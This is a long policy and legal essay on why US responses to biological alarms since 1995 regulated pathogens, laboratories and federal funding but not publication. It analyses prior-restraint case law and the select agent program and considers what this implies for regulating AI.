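# Why US responses to biological shocks controlled materials and funding rather than publication, and what this implies for AI

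## The pattern to be explained

Biosecurity policy is the set of rules and guidance a government uses to try to prevent harm from dangerous pathogens and research on them. Much of US biosecurity policy dates from after 1995, and it grew in response to a series of alarms: a mail-order purchase of plague bacteria, the anthrax letters of 2001, two scientific papers on bird flu, a run of laboratory accidents, and the Covid-19 pandemic. Each time, the federal government tightened controls on pathogens, on the laboratories that keep them, or on the research it funds, but it did not require scientists to get permission before publishing unclassified results.

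The usual explanation is that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, makes a ban on publication very hard to defend in court, and that scientists and journals opposed such controls and offered to police themselves. If that explanation is right, it suggests where binding rules would fall after a comparable alarm about AI.

### Dual-use research

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results or products someone could also use to cause serious harm. The potential for harm may not be obvious at the start. In 2001, Australian researchers working on fertility and pest control accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice (Tu, *Between Publishing and Perishing?*). The result raised the fear that a similar change to smallpox, a close relative of mousepox, would defeat the human vaccine.

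Much ordinary microbiology is dual-use in this broad sense, so officials work with a narrower category, "dual use research of concern". The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) limited this category to work that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that a person could misapply directly, with broad consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or national security. It also confined review to 15 listed pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental outcome. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, found 785 projects involving the listed agents and judged only ten of them to be of concern, seven of those on influenza, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service briefing.

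### Shocks

A shock is a sudden, widely noticed event that puts a danger on the political agenda. Political scientists call it a focusing event, a term John Kingdon coined in a 1984 book on how issues reach governments. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the theory that grew from it, in which policy-making has three streams: the problems competing for officials' attention, the solutions that specialists put forward, and the political mood. When the streams join, a window opens briefly, and people try to get their favoured solutions adopted. A crisis can help open the window, but what a government adopts depends partly on which solutions are ready.

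Birkland's *After Disaster* tightened Kingdon's loose definition of a focusing event for the study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of harm, to a definable area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. It is called "potential" because nobody can tell in advance whether an event will change anything. Many disasters produce a burst of attention but no new policy, and DeLeo and colleagues give school shootings as an example.

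They also conclude that Covid-19 does not fit the classic definition, because it spread over weeks, it was global, and officials knew of it before the public did. But in their statistical comparison of disease outbreaks from 1995 to 2020, it had by far the largest effect on attention, both in Congress and in the *New York Times*. Covid-19 counts as a shock only in a looser sense. The bird flu papers are also an odd case, because they injured no one and the alarm was about what a reader might do with them.

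### Four points of control

A government that wants to reduce the danger from an experiment can control its materials, the people and places involved, its funding, or the publication of its results. For example, suppose a university microbiologist wants to know whether a farm animal virus could become able to escape the vaccine that farmers now rely on.

A control on materials stops the supplier from shipping the virus until the government has a record of who is sending it, who will receive it and why. A control on people and places goes further by requiring the university to register the laboratory and open it to inspection, and everyone with access to pass a background check. Because it covers possession, it applies even if the microbiologist already has the virus in a freezer, when a rule on shipping would make no difference.

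A federal agency can control research through its grants. It can refuse a proposal or attach a funding condition, a duty the microbiologist accepts in return for government money, such as redesigning the riskiest step. A private foundation could still pay for the original design.

A publication mandate would apply once the microbiologist has written up the result. The law would require the microbiologist to submit the manuscript to a federal office, and the journal could not print it without that office's approval, regardless of who funded the research.

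Controls on materials, laboratories and money mostly operate before there is a result, so they depend on somebody's guess about what the work will show, which can be wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH had funded both bird flu projects and did not know that their results were dual-use until the authors submitted their manuscripts. Surprises like this come to light at the publication stage, which is late because colleagues may have heard the findings long before. Tu reports that Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University scientist who wanted all such bird flu research to stop, called publication controls "utterly futile".

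The categories overlap only when a funding condition governs publication, for example by requiring grant-holders to show manuscripts to the agency before publishing them. Unlike a publication mandate, which binds everyone, such a condition binds only those who accept the funding. The government can already control publication through classification, the formal designation of information as secret, but this covers only what officials have designated.

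### Five shocks and the responses to them

A response is binding if ignoring it can lead to a criminal penalty or the loss of a registration or grant. What follows applies that test to US responses since 1995.

| Shock | Binding response | What the response left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1995: mail-order plague | Materials: a 1996 law, and rules in force from 1997, on transfers of listed pathogens | Laboratories that held listed pathogens without transferring them; publication |
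| 2001: anthrax letters | Materials, people and places: laws of 2001 and 2002 on possession, use and transfer | Pathogens not on the list; publication |
| 2011: bird flu papers | Money: a 2012 review of federally funded research on 15 pathogens and toxins | Privately funded research; publication, apart from possible grant terms and requests for voluntary redaction |
| 2014: accidents in federal laboratories | Money: a pause in new federal funding for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Research with other funding, which was subject only to a request to pause; publication |
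| 2020 onward: Covid-19 | Money: a May 2025 executive order and a July 2026 policy against "dangerous gain-of-function research" | Most research at institutions without federal money; journals' decisions |

Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist from Ohio, used a fraudulent order to buy plague bacteria from a Maryland repository of microorganisms. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and received 18 months' probation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*. Wire fraud covers deceit rather than the handling of pathogens. Congress responded by requiring federal rules on the transfer of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on a government list.

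The anthrax letters made 22 people ill and killed five. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, an official history, links the letters directly to the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and to a second statute in 2002, which extended the rules from transfer to possession and use. In the table, these two laws are the last measures passed by Congress. Every measure after 2002 came from the executive branch and worked through federal funding.

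In March 2012, the government responded to the bird flu papers by telling agencies to review the research they were funding. Two groups had made the virus able to pass through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board first urged the journals to leave out details, then changed its mind. In October 2014, the government went further and paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cited a recent series of safety incidents at government research facilities as background. The pause covered projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The U.S. Government (2014) only encouraged scientists with existing or private funding to join the pause.

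Of the rows in the table, Covid-19 shows the weakest link between shock and response. DeLeo and colleagues counted eleven federal laws on the pandemic by the third quarter of 2020, and found that they dealt with relief and immediate response rather than preventing another such crisis. Five years passed before a White House order under a new administration, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), cited the pandemic as one reason to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the order came a day before an oversight policy issued in 2024 was due to take effect. The pandemic may have been as much a justification for the order as a cause of it.

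The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, set out the detailed rules. It bans federal funding for the dangerous category and requires outside review of projects that might fall into it. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Journals, by contrast, "should consider" setting up review procedures for papers on such research.

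Federal policy also generally did not cover privately funded research, except under the select agent rules, the Congressional Research Service wrote in 2025. The 2026 policy narrows that gap a little by requiring institutions that take federal life-science money to report risky work they do with other money. It only strongly encourages institutions that take no such money to adopt similar oversight. In the policy's first footnote, the U.S. Government concedes that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require further legislation.

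The funding policies also covered some communication of research. Under the 2012 policy, an agency could include in a grant a plan for how, when and how widely the researchers would communicate their results. Under the 2026 policy, a project's safeguards may include telling journal publishers about the work before submitting a manuscript. The pattern is therefore defensible only in a narrow form, which is that no binding response imposed a general duty on scientists or journals to get permission to publish, whoever funded the work.

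In its 2013 briefing to Congress, the Congressional Research Service listed options that included federal licences for researchers and a requirement to submit manuscripts containing sensitive results for federal review before publication. Lack of awareness therefore doesn't explain why there was no publication mandate.

The table includes only shocks that were followed by a binding response. It is therefore evidence about the form that controls take, but it cannot show how often an alarm about biology leads to no binding rule.

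### The argument in five premises

The usual explanation, extended to AI, runs as follows.

1. After each shock the binding responses acted on materials, on people and places, or on money, and none of them imposed a general publication mandate. This is a claim of fact, and anyone can check it against the statutes and policies.

2. A publication mandate would meet a heavy constitutional presumption against it. Lawyers call a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication a prior restraint, and American courts are far more hostile to it than to a penalty afterwards. The court decisions are a matter of record. How judges would apply them to a mandate for biology is a prediction, since no such mandate exists.

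3. Scientists and journals resisted publication controls and offered self-regulation instead. This too is a claim of fact. Many journal editors, for instance, have screened manuscripts for weapons potential since 2003, a practice that they adopted, according to the Congressional Research Service, while the government was considering requirements of its own.

4. The constitutional presumption and the scientists' resistance caused the government to leave publication alone. This is a causal claim, and the order of events cannot establish it. Support would have to come from evidence that officials wanted a mandate and gave it up for these reasons, or from countries and sciences where one of the two obstacles was missing.

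5. The same causes would operate after a shock in AI, so binding controls would again fall on the counterparts of materials, laboratories and grants, and not on publication. This is a prediction. It needs the causal claim to be true, and it also needs AI to resemble biology in the respects that matter.

The causal premise could be wrong even if all the factual premises are correct. Officials might have controlled pathogens because a vial is easier to track than an idea, or used grant terms because these needed no vote in Congress. They might have agreed with Ebright that stopping a paper achieves little. In any of these cases, the government could have left publication alone even without the First Amendment or protests from scientists, and the forecast for AI would have to start from different causes.

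## Prior restraint: what the First Amendment would do to a ban on publishing biology

Congress has never passed a ban on publishing biology, so the forecast that judges would strike one down rests mainly on three cases about newspapers and magazines. In the last, in 1979, the government persuaded a trial judge to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works.

### Restraint before publication and punishment after it

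Suppose the microbiologist working on the farm animal virus has finished a paper. Under a licensing law, which is a prior restraint, publishing it without a licence would be an offence even if the paper were harmless. Under a law that penalises dangerous publications afterwards, the microbiologist could publish first, and prosecutors would then have to persuade a jury that the paper broke the law.

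The distinction comes from England, where printers once needed a licence from the state. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, wrote that liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications", and that anyone who published something improper or illegal must take the consequences afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted him in the leading American case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). The Court accepted that press freedom must mean more than this, since a government could also silence people by punishing harmless publications, but it treated freedom from prior restraint as the core of press freedom.

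The case concerned a Minnesota statute that let officials ask a judge to suppress a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Near's paper had devoted nine editions chiefly to charges against public officers. A state court had barred him from publishing more such charges, and he risked a fine or prison for contempt of court if he did. The justices called this system "the essence of censorship" and struck the statute down, but left the officials free to sue for libel.

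In Near v. Minnesota, the Supreme Court also listed exceptions to the rule against prior restraint. A government could restrain obscenity and incitement to violence, and in wartime it could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops. Later arguments for suppressing dangerous science usually start from the troopship example, because it shows that some true facts are too dangerous to print. But an enemy can act on a sailing date at once, hardly anyone else needs it, and it stops being dangerous when the ship arrives. A laboratory method differs because it stays useful for years, to friends and enemies alike.

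### The Pentagon Papers

In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case, the government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. In a short unsigned opinion, it repeated that any system of prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and found that the government had not overcome that presumption.

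The six justices in the majority each wrote separately, and they disagreed about what could overcome the presumption. Black and Douglas thought that the First Amendment left no room for restraining the press. Brennan would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to the loss of a ship already at sea, and he rejected any restraint based on "surmise or conjecture". He was willing to assume that the government might be justified in suppressing information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, but it had not alleged anything of that sort. Stewart's test was whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation.

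White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he voted for the newspapers because the restraint lacked "express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". Marshall pointed out that Congress had refused in 1917 to let the president prohibit the publication of defence information, and he thought judges should not grant a power that Congress had withheld. He also recognized that officials might prefer an injunction because enforcing one may be more convenient than winning a conviction from a jury.

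For biology, the opinions of White and Marshall matter most. The government lost their votes partly because it had no statute to rely on, and Stewart, who joined White's opinion, wrote that judges would have to decide the constitutionality of a specific law if Congress passed one. A publication mandate from Congress would be such a law, so the Pentagon Papers case is weaker evidence against it than against a president's attempt to censor a journal on his own authority.

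### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later the government did have a statute. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical accuracy of an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Officials replied that much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until a full trial.

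Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. He found only that it could help a medium-sized nation "to move faster". He based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage First Amendment rights, but a later court could correct the error. Nobody could correct a mistaken decision to allow publication, which "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

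This reasoning is powerful and hard to limit. Once the possible harm is large enough, even a small chance of it outweighs any loss of speech, so the government needs to show very little about how likely the harm is. Brennan had ruled out restraints based on what "could" or "might" happen. Warren's central finding was about what could happen, but he still concluded that the evidence met Stewart's test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

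Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers on three grounds. They were historical, and the government had given no convincing reason to think that publishing them would do more than embarrass it. The third ground, which he called the "most vital difference", was the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids anyone to disclose "restricted data" with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The Act's definition covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that officials have not declassified, even if the author never worked for the government. No federal law treats data about pathogens this way. But Warren also wrote that he would have been justified in granting the injunction without any statute.

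The opinion mentions biology once, where Warren summarizes the Federation of American Scientists' case for mediation. The Federation had warned that recombinant DNA "could someday surface means of destruction that ought not be published". Warren decided nothing about biology, but Vanzant, in *Dangerous Minds*, an article on controlling biological research, mistakenly quotes the warning as the court's own observation and adds that the day has come.

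No higher court reviewed his reasoning. While the magazine's appeal was pending, physicists at a national laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Another letter, from a private citizen, then appeared in print. The government dropped the case, the appeals court lifted the injunction, and the article came out that November. The decision shows that a judge may restrain a technical article when the feared harm is large enough. It is a weak precedent, however, because it came from a single trial judge and the order lasted only months.

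### National security in recent speech cases

Since then the Supreme Court has developed tests of varying strictness for laws that burden speech. A law that singles out speech for its content usually gets strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. If a law has some other aim and only happens to burden speech, it gets intermediate scrutiny, and the government needs only an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest.

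The government has done well in court when it invokes national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting foreign terrorist organizations, even when the support was training in peaceful ways to settle disputes. The Court called the fight against terrorism "an urgent objective of the highest order", a phrase that *Science as Speech* (Ram 2017) applies to research on pathogens. But the ban applied to speech coordinated with particular groups and did not restrict independent advocacy, whereas a journal article is addressed to everyone.

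In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law banning TikTok in the United States unless the app was separated from Chinese control. The Court accepted what it called Congress's "well-supported national security concerns" (quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*). Because the app carried the speech of a vast number of people, the ruling suggests real deference to such concerns. However, the Court applied only intermediate scrutiny, an easier test for the government to meet, because the law was neutral about content and was based on a foreign adversary's control of the company (Dorsey & Whitney, *The Supreme Court of the United States issued one decision today*). A ban on publishing certain laboratory methods would depend entirely on what a paper contains, so the TikTok ruling gives no basis for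 applying the easier test to it.

The lower court's decision in the same case helps the government more. That court upheld the law under a stricter standard, finding that the security interest was compelling and the law narrowly tailored, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*. Judges worried enough about a foreign threat may therefore decide that a law passes even the stricter test.

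In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Colorado defended a law that banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. It argued that the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court rejected that defence eight to one for therapy that consists of talking, as Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) explains. It sent the case back to the lower courts for strict scrutiny, SCOTUSblog reported. By the same reasoning, Congress presumably could not avoid strict scrutiny of a ban on publishing biology by calling a scientific paper a "transfer of capability". The parallel is imperfect, because the Colorado law favoured one viewpoint over another and a rule on laboratory methods need not.

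### A licence to publish

Suppose that after a new alarm Congress makes it a crime to publish, without a federal license, methods that make a pathogen more transmissible. Vanzant sketched a similar statute. Authors would submit their work to a review board, which could order secrecy for a limited period, with criminal penalties for disobedience. Vanzant modeled the statute on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention secret.

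Vanzant doubted that Congress has the power to pass such a law. An inventor who chooses to apply for a patent accepts the government's terms in return for a monopoly, whereas a scientist submitting a paper to a private journal asks the government for nothing. Ram thinks federal and state governments probably have enough authority to regulate infectious-disease research. Ram's view seems better, given how much commerce Congress already regulates, and the main dispute would be over free speech.

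A judge would start by presuming the law invalid. The government would be in a worse position than in 1979 in one respect. Judge Warren restrained parts of a single article after reading it and affidavits from both sides, whereas the new law would hold up every paper in its category before anyone had found it dangerous. When states licensed films, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case. A biology statute would need at least that safeguard, and even that might not be enough, because the film cases rest, as Justice Brennan noted in 1971, on the idea that the Constitution doesn't protect obscenity, and nobody believes that about science.

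The nearest modern test concerned encryption software. In 1999 two of three appeals judges held that federal restrictions on posting it online were an unconstitutional prior restraint, but their court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the decision. The government relaxed the restrictions before the rehearing took place. Weinstein (2009), in *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science*, takes this inconclusive history as a sign of how hard such questions are.

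The government could easily show a compelling interest in preventing a pandemic, but it would have more trouble showing that publishing the paper would lead to one. Someone would have to read the method, want to do harm, obtain the pathogen and have the skill to make the method work. Under Brennan's test, that chain is too long. Warren's approach would let a judge find that the scale of the harm makes up for its uncertainty.

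Strict scrutiny would also require the government to show that no less restrictive measure would work. Kraemer and Gostin (2012), in *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, wrote that legally enforced censorship of the scientific press would usually be an unconstitutional prior restraint unless the state had a compelling interest. For sensitive but unclassified information, they thought the key questions were whether the information posed a genuine security risk and whether the restraint was the least restrictive option. The better existing controls on pathogens and laboratories work, the harder it would be for the government to argue that only censorship can prevent the harm. The government could reply that American laboratory rules don't apply to readers in other countries.

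A law that keeps the method from attackers also keeps it from the people watching for the next outbreak, unless the licence allows it to be shared with them. When the federal advisory board withdrew its objection to the bird flu papers in 2012, it said that understanding specific mutations might improve international disease surveillance.

Vagueness is a separate ground for striking down a law, and "more transmissible" is a vague phrase. A ban that used it would leave unclear which animals counted and how large an increase was needed. It would also be unclear whether the ban covered a method that worked in one laboratory and failed in another, or a paper that described only the resulting virus, from which an expert could guess the method. Warren held that the Atomic Energy Act was clear enough, but by then officials had told the editors that the article contained restricted data and offered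 to help remove it. A microbiologist deciding whether to submit a manuscript would have only the statute. Vanzant saw that a narrow definition misses dangers nobody has discovered yet, while a broad one covers harmless work.

Finally, the same knowledge may already be public or soon become public elsewhere. One of the two bird flu projects was in the Netherlands, and an American licensing office would have no authority over a Dutch journal. Ram argues that efforts to suppress scientific publications have mostly become pointless for this sort of reason, as with the hydrogen bomb. Weinstein describes a smaller example from 2005, when the government asked a journal not to print a model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply. The editors delayed the article, reviewed the concerns and then published it because they concluded that an attacker could already find all the critical information with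 a simple web search.

The statute's defenders would have their best chance if Congress wrote it narrowly. It might cover only the detailed methods for a short list of pathogens, allow the findings to be published, exempt anything already published, and lapse after a few months unless a judge extended it. Defenders could then argue that Congress had supplied the authorization that White found lacking in 1971. They could also draw on Warren's caution. He was reassured that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, whereas Vanzant argues that the skills and equipment for genetic engineering have become cheap and common. A pathogen that spreads between people can also do damage far out of proportion to the resources of whoever releases it. Even Ram, who favours strong protection for research, allows that knowledge capable only of harm might be treated differently, and cites one type of experiment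 that the advisory board thought had no public health benefit.

Opponents would answer that such a statute is either too narrow to work or too broad to be upheld. If it covers only unpublished methods for a few listed pathogens, it misses surprises like the mousepox result, but if it covers whatever might turn out to be dangerous, thousands of ordinary papers have to wait for approval from an official who cannot know their value. A determined author can also post the text anonymously in minutes, a power that Vanzant calls the "publisher's veto". Judges are reluctant to approve a heavy burden on speech when the burden probably won't achieve its purpose.

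Courts would very probably strike down a general licensing law. How they would rule on a narrow, temporary one is uncertain, especially if the case reached them during an epidemic, when judges would give the most weight to the disparity of risk. The second premise of the usual explanation is therefore right about the presumption against prior restraint, but officials who wanted a mandate still had an arguable case.

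### Punishing an author afterwards

A 1999 federal law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), already makes it a crime to teach or distribute information on making or using a weapon of mass destruction, including a biological weapon, with the intent that someone use the information in a federal crime of violence. The law also bans giving the information to a particular person while knowing that this person intends such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

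Neither rule covers a virologist who publishes to help vaccine makers, even one who realizes that some unknown reader might misuse the paper. Requiring intent makes the law easier to defend, because it distinguishes people who help an attacker on purpose from people who only teach. It also makes the law nearly irrelevant to dual-use research, where the author almost always means well. The Atomic Energy Act requires only "reason to believe" that the data will cause injury. A biology statute with that wording could reach a journal article, but it would be much more vulnerable in court.

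Eugene Volokh's law article *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) examines speech that helps some listeners commit crimes, whether or not the speaker wants that, as chemistry textbooks and detective novels can. Volokh would generally protect such speech, and Weinstein reports his view that the search for scientific truth deserves as much protection as political argument. But Volokh would make a few exceptions, including one for speech that could facilitate extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack. That exception leaves room for restricting the papers that worry biosecurity officials. Weinstein would leave more to legislatures, arguing that many limits on science raise questions of social welfare rather than fundamental rights.

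In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White warned the newspapers that defeating an injunction did not make them immune from prosecution. He pointed to a statute that makes it a crime to publish classified information about codes and communications intelligence, and said he would have no difficulty upholding convictions under it on facts that would not justify a prior restraint. A similar law against publishing a defined class of pathogen methods would still face strict scrutiny, because it would restrict speech based on its content, but it would avoid the special presumption against prior restraints.

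Supporters of the usual explanation seldom address this weakness in it. If prior restraint doctrine were the whole obstacle, Congress could have left scientists free to publish and punished publication of the most dangerous papers afterwards. It has not done that for biology either. One possible reason is that, as Vanzant observes, a prosecution cannot retrieve a method once it is out, so the threat helps only if it deters, and it may deter careful scientists with useful papers more than reckless ones.

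### Whether an experiment is speech

If courts protect a paper, they might also protect the experiment that produced it, because a government that could forbid research at will would have little need to censor the results. The Supreme Court has never decided whether there is a constitutional right to do research.

Ram rejects two popular arguments for a First Amendment right to do research. The first treats an experiment as expressive conduct, like burning a flag in protest. Ram responds that a scientist working alone in a lab is trying to learn something, not to communicate with an audience as a protester is. The second argument would protect research as a necessary step towards publication, much as some lawyers think newsgathering is protected. Ram objects that this argument has no limit, since it could also give people a constitutional right to bake a cake if they planned to blog about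 it.

Ram looks instead at the government's purpose. The starting point is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card as a protest. The Court said that a rule on conduct mixed with speech is valid if it passes four tests:

1. The government has the constitutional power to make the rule.
2. The rule serves an important or substantial interest.
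3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing free expression.
4. The rule restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

Ram changes the third test to ask whether the government is trying to suppress the production of knowledge. Banning an experiment because of what people might learn from it would then be presumptively invalid. A rule requiring the same experiment to take place in a high-containment laboratory would probably stand, because its purpose is to keep the pathogen from escaping.

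Other scholars think the First Amendment protects less. In 2005, the law professor Barry McDonald concluded that it contains no right to research as such. In his account, it protects scientific expression, which includes receiving information, recording observations and publishing results, and a restriction on research is suspect to the extent that it burdens those activities. A company scientist who never publishes would have a weaker claim than an academic. Keane, in *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research*, also argued for limited protection, disagreeing with commentators who thought the First Amendment obviously protected cloning, stem cell research and even work on biological weapons.

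Under all three positions, the First Amendment protects a journal article and permits a containment rule. They differ on a law that forbids a safe experiment because its result would be dangerous to know. Ram considers such a law censorship at an earlier stage. On McDonald's view, the scientist would have to show that the law burdens expression, and a court that found no burden could uphold it with little scrutiny of its purpose.

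Ram's test is hard to apply when a rule has two purposes. Officials may want to stop an experiment on a flu virus both because the virus could escape and because an attacker could use the published results. Ram concedes that identifying a legislature's purpose is not straightforward, yet treats the 2014 funding pause as an example of fear about how people might use the results, although NIH's own notice cited a series of laboratory accidents. A legislature with legal advice would cite accidents in the preamble and omit the risk of an attack, and a judge would then have to decide whether to believe the stated purpose.

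### The vial and the description

A rule on possessing a vial of virus raises few of these difficulties. The virus can infect people whether or not anyone has read about it, so the government can justify the rule without mentioning ideas. The rule applies equally to everyone who holds a vial, whatever they think or plan to say. Even under Ram's test, a requirement to register the vial and lock it up is aimed at the dangers of handling it. The government doesn't have to prove that this particular vial would cause immediate and irreparable damage, just as it can require a permit for dynamite without proving that a particular stick will explode.

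Any harm from a written description of a virus comes through what readers learn from it. To ban its publication, the government must justify keeping that knowledge from readers who include vaccine developers and critics of its own biosecurity policy. A ban would also be harder to enforce than controls on materials. Inspectors can count, seize and destroy vials, but the hydrogen bomb case showed how quickly a secret can get out through letters written by other people.

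The line between a pathogen and a description of it is less firm than it was when Congress first regulated pathogens. Vanzant worried mainly that someone could use a published genome to build a virus from scratch, in which case the description would provide much of what a vial of the virus does. That strengthens the security argument for controlling descriptions, but it does not turn a description into conduct for constitutional purposes. A legislature that wants to limit its legal risk can regulate the physical steps needed to turn the text into a virus.

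## Controls on possessing pathogens and registering laboratories

Congress wrote the rules on possessing dangerous pathogens in 1996, 2001 and 2002. Before then, federal law allowed private citizens to keep plague bacteria at home unless prosecutors could prove that they intended to use the bacteria as a weapon.

### The gaps that Congress closed

Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria in May 1995, then pestered the supplier about the order until its staff grew suspicious and alerted the authorities. The Spokesman-Review reported that investigators found three vials in the glove compartment of his car, and carbines, blasting caps and white separatist literature at his house. Tests showed that the bacteria had lost much of their potency. Harris had falsely told the supplier that the bacteria were for his employer, and prosecutors charged him only with that lie. They were shaken to learn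 that no federal law restricted possession of the bacteria.

The closest existing law, from 1990, made it a crime to possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's title on *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* shows that the offence did not then cover possession for protective or other peaceful purposes. Harris said he was researching a book on biological warfare, so prosecutors would have had to prove his real intent.

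The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act became law on April 24, 1996, while Harris's case was still open. The Justice Department (1998) dates his probation order to exactly a year later. In the Act's section on pathogens, Congress found that the law should regulate both the transfer and the possession of hazardous agents, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's title on *The Public Health and Welfare*. But the rules it ordered covered only transfers. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to list the dangerous agents, register the laboratories that shipped or received them, and set safety and training requirements. The job went to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The Federal Select Agent Program describes the CDC's oversight in those years as "more hands-off".

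After 1997 the supplier could not legally have mailed plague to Harris, because he was not a registered recipient. But a laboratory that already had plague and never sent it anywhere still did not have to report it, and neither did anyone who had grown the bacteria from a natural source. In February 1998 the Justice Department charged Harris and another man over their activities in Nevada, then moved within about a week to dismiss the charges. It continued to pursue Harris for violating his probation, so its case against him still rested on the old fraud conviction.

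The anthrax letters led Congress to regulate possession. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 was the first law to do so, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, and it created two crimes. One is knowingly possessing any biological agent, listed or not, of a type or in a quantity that no protective, research or other peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the person planned to use the agent as a weapon, which closed the gap that Harris had exposed.

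The other crime applies only to select agents and only to a "restricted person". That term covers people indicted for or convicted of a serious crime, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people unlawfully in the country, and anyone who has been committed to a mental institution. It also covers people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces and most nationals of countries that the State Department lists as supporters of terrorism. In 2004 Congress added members and agents of terrorist organizations.

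Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, was one of the first people affected by the change. He had saved anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reports that he faced prison and large fines and ended up with a record.

The 2001 law barred certain people from holding select agents, but it gave the government no way to know who held them. Investigators tracing the anthrax in the letters had no complete list of the laboratories that kept it. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 addressed this by requiring everyone who possessed a listed agent to notify HHS within 90 days. After that, possession and use required registration. The Act also added security requirements to the older safety ones, allowed inspections, and gave the Department of Agriculture matching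 powers over diseases of animals and plants. By the end of 2003, the new Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run jointly, had registered 521 institutions.

Probably none of these laws would have stopped the letters. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory, had sent them. Ivins had died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no jury tested the conclusion. If it is right, the anthrax came from someone who had authorized access and would have passed a check for criminal convictions.

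Later changes focused more on insiders. A presidential order of July 2010, reprinted in the U.S. Code's section on *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, directed HHS and the Department of Agriculture to identify the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, now called Tier 1. It also directed a panel of federal experts to advise on how to ensure that people working with those agents were reliable. A 2012 rule set stricter physical and information security standards for Tier 1 and shortened the overall list of controlled agents.

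### One laboratory in the system

The Department of Health and Human Services must list any agent that could pose a severe threat to public health. It considers how sick the agent makes people, how it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. It must review the list at least every two years. The Department of Agriculture keeps a similar list of agents that threaten animals and plants. A virus that threatens both people and livestock is an "overlap" agent, and both departments regulate it.

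The university therefore has to register. Its application describes the building, the agents, the people who will have access, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. Inspectors visit to check this information before the university gets its certificate, which it must normally renew every three years. Approval can take years. Of the 15 new applications the Federal Select Agent Program considered in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, and one it approved dated from 2019.

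At the end of 2024 the program had 230 registered institutions, of which 36 per cent were academic, 29 per cent state or local government, 17 per cent commercial, 13 per cent federal and the rest private non-profits. Institutions must register on the same terms whether or not they receive federal grants.

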